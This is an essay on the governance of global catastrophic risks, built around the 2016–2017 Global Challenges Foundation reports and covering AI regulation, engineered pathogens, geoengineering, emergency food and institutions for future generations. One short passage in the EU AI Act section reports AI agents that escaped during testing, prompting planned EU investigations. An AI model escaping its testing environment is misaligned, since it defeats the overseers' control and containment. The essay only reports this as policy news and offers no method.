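But the reviews came late. Sixteen years passed between the first limit and the second, and ten more before the third, which the EPA finished only after the American Lung Association took it to court. Such delays would matter more for AI, which changes much faster than the science of dust. Regular reviews also give industry repeated chances to lobby. Truckers fought the 1997 limits all the way to the Supreme Court and lost, but in November 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked a court to throw out its own 2024 limit. The 2014 brief had predicted this kind of pressure, because the costs of regulation fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone.

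Working closely with researchers carries some of the same danger, because the people who understand a technology best often make their living from it. This is especially true of AI, where many leading experts work for the companies that governments want to regulate.

The hardest objection for this report is that adaptive regulation relies on evidence from past harm. Dirty air kills some people every year, so the EPA could count the deaths. But according to the 2014 brief, we can't rely on trial and error to learn how to handle catastrophic technologies. Planned reviews can still help if near misses and laboratory tests provide evidence about the worst case, but nobody knows how much they provide.

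### What governments built for AI

Government AI safety institutes are the closest match to the first recommendation. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Their technical researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both depend largely on companies' consent for access to unreleased models, so they are better at understanding the risks than at stopping companies from taking them.

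The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to the second recommendation.

| Step | US limits on particles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | Limit on all airborne dust (1971) | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, with extra ones above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Data | Air monitors and health studies | Model evaluations and reports of serious incidents |
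| Review | Every five years | Lists of banned and high-risk uses every year; the whole law by August 2029, then every four years |
| Revision | New limits in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024 | The Commission can change the high-risk list and the training threshold itself; most other changes need new legislation |

The act also does much more than lay the groundwork. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

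The act has lagged behind the technology from the start. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI (2026) estimates, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 28,000-fold over the four years between general reviews. The act's threshold counts training operations, not cost, so the two won't change at the same rate, but a threshold that the Commission leaves unchanged will probably miss a growing number of capable models.

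The first big attempt to revise the rules also did not follow the review schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly because companies had complained about the burden.

The escaped agents may become the first serious test of the new powers. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to the same Reuters report. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the testing in which the agents escaped, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the exemption does turn out to be a gap in the rules, it is the kind that scheduled reviews are meant to close.

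The international declarations of autumn 2026 are much weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The shared alerts would supply data, but there is no rule to revise in response. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. The US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General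 asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The proposed framework would go further than anything Farquhar recommended in HuffPost.

### Engineered pathogens

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief warned that synthetic biology could produce a disease that is very lethal, spreads easily and causes no symptoms for a long time. A small group might create one without the rare materials that a nuclear weapon needs, and an accident could be as bad as an attack. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work in January 2012 and ended the pause themselves a year later, although other virologists objected. The foundation's 2015 survey cites an estimate that each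 laboratory-year of this research would kill 180 to 1,100 people on average, almost entirely because of the small chance of a pandemic.

The 2016 advice for biotechnology was the same as for AI. The 2014 brief was more specific and called for companies that make DNA to order to screen every order and verify every customer. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered these rules replaced within 90 days, but it missed the deadline. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. Governments have worked on risks from biotechnology for longer than on those from advanced AI, but have adopted fewer binding rules for them.

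The 2016 report listed AI and engineered pathogens as separate risks, though its authors noted a year later that AI could help people create other dangerous technologies. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on biology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) and 7% of the internet-only group (roughly five) completed the core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though again not significantly.

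The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much less informative about trained biologists or current models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic (2026) treated that model as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds for biology, which concerns help with existing chemical or biological weapons.

### Geoengineering

ScienceAlert gave carbon sequestration as its example of geoengineering that might backfire, but *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* was mainly concerned with reflecting sunlight, usually by spraying particles into the stratosphere. This could cool the planet quickly and cheaply enough for one country to do it alone. The 2014 brief listed drought, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as possible side effects.

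The Global Priorities Project judged that only one known direct effect of geoengineering could threaten humanity's future. If a thick layer of sprayed particles had been offsetting a lot of warming and the spraying stopped for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. A war or pandemic could stop the spraying, so geoengineering might add a second catastrophe to the first. There are also political dangers. A country might blame a natural drought on its neighbour's spraying or try to reverse the cooling, and the prospect of a cheap fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions.

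No treaty specifically governs this kind of geoengineering. In 2010, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked countries to hold off, but the request was not binding. Governments at the UN Environment Assembly failed in 2019 and again in 2024 to agree on even a study of the subject. In 2025, a British government agency announced about £57 million for research, including small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million to develop the technology. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. Britain's programme follows the first half of the 2016 advice, but almost nobody has started on the second half.

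### AI in the foundation's later reports

The foundation's next report gave AI less space. According to PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), its main chapters covered risks such as climate change, pandemics and asteroids, along with the official bodies that manage them. AI appeared in one of three expert articles at the end, probably the one listed in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Library* as "Recent Progress in AI and Efforts to Ensure its Safety". The foundation may have left AI out of the main chapters because there was little to report about AI regulators in 2017.

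The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) again had separate chapters on AI and solar geoengineering. The contributors included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

The foundation has since narrowed the subject to AI in military decision-making. This is easier to explain to governments than superintelligence, and it relates to the nuclear false alarms, because faster machines could leave leaders even less time to notice a mistake. But it leaves out most of the 2016 report's concerns about AI, since a company with no military customers could also build an AI whose goals don't match human values.

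## Recommendations for all the risks: underinvestment, future generations and recovery

The 2016 report also gave advice that applied to every risk on its list. This advice was based on the claim that governments spend too little on catastrophes of any kind, and would probably still spend too little if they understood the science perfectly.

### Why governments spend too little

Reducing the risk of a global catastrophe is a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it pays. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. Finland, which paid for the 2017 report, produces about 0.3% of world output, so its share of the benefit would be less than $300 million. It would lose money by paying for the project alone, and would do best if somebody else paid.

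The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its share of the benefit would be roughly $25 billion, which is ample reason to pay the whole bill. Something similar has happened with asteroids, where NASA has funded most of the search. By the time of the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, astronomers had found about 94% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. So free riding explains the behaviour of small countries better than that of large ones, at least where one country can do the job alone. No country can do so where a single careless laboratory elsewhere could undo everyone's work.

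The other explanations apply to large countries too. Most of the people who would benefit can't vote because they haven't been born, and politicians who face an election every few years get little credit for preventing a disaster decades away. Governments also tend to act after a disaster, which is too late if the first one is bad enough. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief added that a few well-informed speculators can move the market price of an ordinary risk that everyone else ignores, but governments have to agree on how serious a shared risk is before they can split the cost.

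People are also bad at responding to scale. The 2017 report cites a 1992 study in which three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Countries do sometimes overcome these obstacles. The Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989, phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly every state has ratified it. The Global Priorities Project stressed that the treaty had no central enforcement body. But it did restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out costly, and manufacturers were already developing substitutes, which made joining fairly cheap. It is hard to think of a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons or advanced AI.

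### The $200 billion estimate

The 2014 brief estimated the expected loss from a technological catastrophe at "at least $200 billion" a year. It took world output of $70 trillion a year, assumed no growth, and discounted the future at 3% a year. All future output is then worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion today. The brief assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of this and had a 10% chance of happening over a century, or 0.1% a year. Multiplying the value of future output by the share destroyed and the annual chance gives $233 billion a year, which the brief rounded down.

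Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $233 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% | $140 billion |
| Output grows 2% a year forever | $700 billion |
| World recovers steadily over 20 years | $58 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys everything | $2.3 trillion |
| Chance of 1% per century | $23 billion |

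The result is proportional to both the probability and the share of output lost. The brief called a loss of one tenth conservative, which it is for a complete collapse. But it also assumed that the loss would be permanent, and a world that lost a tenth of its output might well recover within a generation.

The probability is the weakest input. It comes from an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most experts. Spread over a century, the 10% also happens to give the same annual figure Stern assumed for extinction.

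The $200 billion figure is the value of removing the whole risk, so it would not be a sensible budget even if every input were right. A programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth about $2 billion a year, and the brief gives no estimate of how much risk any programme would remove. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that societies may invest so little partly because nobody has expressed the benefits in money. That may be true, but a finance ministry would also need to know how much risk its spending would remove.

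### Who could act

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted to say who should act as well as what to do. In his HuffPost summary, Farquhar assigned most of the work to governments and the WHO, and thought most of the available steps "require deeper international coordination". This is a little awkward, since a lack of coordination is supposed to cause the underspending.

Research on recovery largely avoids the difficulty, because one university or one country can pay for it and publish the results. Farquhar assigned this work to researchers and suggested that they develop alternative food sources.

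### Food without sunlight

A very large eruption or an asteroid impact could darken the sky and ruin harvests, much as a nuclear winter would. The world's grain stocks cover only about four months of use. A food that needs little sunlight would help whatever the cause. Farquhar told Meyer, in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, that being able to produce more of it quickly would make such a winter less likely to become a catastrophe.

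The Global Priorities Project expected a supervolcano to cool the planet by 3–5°C for several years, and thought that people could do little about it except predict eruptions better and prepare to live through one. A smaller eruption, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, ruined harvests in Europe and North America the next year. There is therefore still a case for these foods even if the nuclear-winter models overestimate the smoke.

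Seaweed looks promising. In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues simulated its growth after nuclear wars of different sizes and found that it would still grow well in the tropics. Cooler surface water sinks and mixes with deeper water, which brings up nutrients, so growth increased with the size of the war. They estimated that farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Much of this would go to animal feed and biofuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat large amounts.

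Companies can also grow edible bacteria in tanks. Solar Foods opened a factory near Helsinki in 2024 that feeds microbes on hydrogen and carbon dioxide and can make up to 160 tonnes of protein-rich powder a year. The factory shows that the process works outside a laboratory, but its output is only enough to meet the protein needs of six or seven thousand people.

Both methods depend on a good deal of industry surviving the catastrophe. Seaweed farms need rope, boats and fuel, and the bacteria need a lot of electricity. In *Aftermath*, a feature on recovery, Ashley (2015) asked what survivors would eat and then how they would find electricity, which they would need to make food in factories. Most power stations and ports would still be working after an eruption, but after a large nuclear war, the countries best able to build the factories might have lost their industry. Research since 2016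 makes it more plausible that people could get through several dark years, but it consists mostly of models, which assume more cooperation than survivors might manage.

### A representative for future generations

Farquhar also told Meyer that democracies might handle many of these problems better if an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against the government) or a committee represented people who don't exist yet. Meyer thought the idea was distinctly European and expected that in the United States it would get caught up in the argument over abortion and the rights of the unborn.

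Several countries already had something similar. The 2017 report listed a minister for the future in Sweden, a parliamentary committee in Finland, a commissioner in Wales and a commitment in Japan's constitution. The Welsh commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though it was also worried about the cost.

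Stronger offices have not lasted long. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine bills, but it let the post lapse after one term. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman's in 2012. Governments have a reason to get rid of an office powerful enough to obstruct them, and the future generations it represents can't vote to keep it.

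The 2017 report acknowledged that such offices have weaknesses. Other politicians can ignore a weak office, and departments may stop thinking about the future once it is somebody else's job. A commissioner might also spend their time on pollution or cultural heritage and rarely mention extinction. The report found little evidence on whether any of these institutions works.

The UN Secretary-General's office considered creating a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013, but the plan stalled. In September 2024, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to the broader Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to take account of people not yet born and provides for a meeting to review progress, but it is not binding and creates no court or commissioner. In the pact, member states also warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", which is close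 to the General Assembly statement that the Global Priorities Project proposed in 2017. The project predicted that such a statement would have no noticeable direct effect and would mainly be useful to quote in later negotiations.

### A second attempt at priorities

The 2017 report was meant to identify the few proposals most worth a diplomat's time. The team collected 107 ideas from its own discussions and from workshops with other researchers, then removed duplicates and anything too vague, too specific to one organisation or irrelevant to international bodies. Each member scored the remaining ideas on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do and how much money or effort was already going into them. This left 17, then six, and finally three. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped, including some at Finland's foreign ministry.

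The three recommendations were to develop rules for research on reflecting sunlight, to plan and rehearse an international response to a severe engineered pandemic, and to build international attention to existential risk. None was specific to AI, nor were any of the 17 on the longer list. The closest on that list was a study of how technologies such as blockchain and lie detection might affect diplomacy. This may be because the filter excluded ideas that mattered mainly to one research community, and in 2016 most proposals for safer AI were aimed at the people building it.

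The authors also dropped two proposals for recovery: agreements on stockpiles, because they weren't sure that large ones would be worth the cost, and a catalogue of the knowledge survivors would need, because it seemed better as a separate project. They kept representation of future generations only as one way of building attention.

There was some evidence in 2016 that rehearsals change policy. After an exercise on smallpox exposed how badly prepared the country was, the US government bought enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002. Exercises on engineered diseases have since taken place, but non-profits have organised several of the best known. In 2021, for example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative ran one with the Munich Security Conference on an altered monkeypox virus.

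The 2017 report also gave qualified support to a World Bank fund that would pay poor countries quickly when an epidemic began. The fund had about $500 million of insurance cover, which the report warned was small compared with the $7 billion cost of the Ebola response and recovery. The fund paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the disease had spread around the world. The bank then dropped its plans for a successor.

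### How officials see these risks

Some explanations for underspending can be tested by asking the people who make the decisions. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups, from late 2019 into 2020. Most thought existing arrangements were inadequate. A UN official who worked on health security said, "If a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Another expert predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had gone wrong.

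They gave two kinds of reason. Some described the conflicts of interest that the public-good argument predicts, such as governments having to serve their own citizens first. Others described a lack of time, and one compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". Small efforts won't settle a conflict between nuclear powers, but they can matter a lot when the problem is lack of time. One interviewee said he had persuaded a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which released a significant sum for ethics research.

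The field's vocabulary can put officials off. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like something they already do. Another looked forward to being able to say "global catastrophic risk" to a general without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". Nobody brought up commissioners for future generations unprompted, which suggests that Farquhar's proposal had not spread far, although Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and did not claim that they could speak for officials in general.

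In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, describes as bipartisan. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on such risks within a year and then every ten years. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization", without the 2016 report's threshold of one-tenth of the population, and limits existential risk to extinction. Each report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, the kind of number that had proved embarrassing in the 2016 report. Sensibly, it must also explain what limits the department's ability to assess the risks.

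The law goes further on recovery than any other government action in line with the 2016 advice. It requires federal agencies to plan how to meet people's basic needs if an attack or disaster takes critical infrastructure offline for a long time. The bill also called for a national exercise to test the plan, according to U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*.

The department commissioned the first assessment from the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) appeared about ten months after the legal deadline, with a note that its results don't necessarily reflect the department's views. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets, much the same list as in 2016. The law doesn't require another report until 2033, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI. Nothing in the law's text connects it to the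 2016 report, and Congress had little need of that report as a prompt after living through COVID-19.

### Whose priorities

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that had supplied many of the ideas, published a sharp criticism of the field in 2021. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had tied the study of human extinction to its own moral views, especially the belief that humanity should use technology to fill the far future with as many good lives as possible. The definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential, so somebody has to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from such questions, and the public to have more say in what to do about it. Kemp had also co-written a survey of existing governance for the Global Challenges Foundation, and *An Anthology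 of Global Risk* reprints it.

The 2017 report gives them some support. Its authors consulted widely but mainly with experts, and their own scores determined most of the shortlist. They also quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. In a later study with two colleagues, Stefan Schubert, one of the report's authors, tested a version of this comparison and found that only about a quarter of Americans judged extinction to be uniquely bad in this way, though many more did when asked to imagine a very good future.

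One reply is that the case for spending more doesn't need Parfit's view, or any concern for people not yet born. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. Suppose a programme lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of Americans by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, it would save the lives of 34,000 people alive today, worth about $440 billion at that value. The 2017 authors themselves warned against too much confidence in Parfit's argument.

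This reply works well for pandemic planning or keeping fewer weapons on high alert, if they reduce the risk by anything like that much. It works less well for a refuge in which a few survivors could restart civilisation, because the refuge would do almost nothing for most people now alive. It also doesn't answer the complaint about who chooses. Two groups could agree that governments should spend another $10 billion but disagree about whether to spend it on AI, seaweed or vaccines, and in 2017 six authors largely made that choice.
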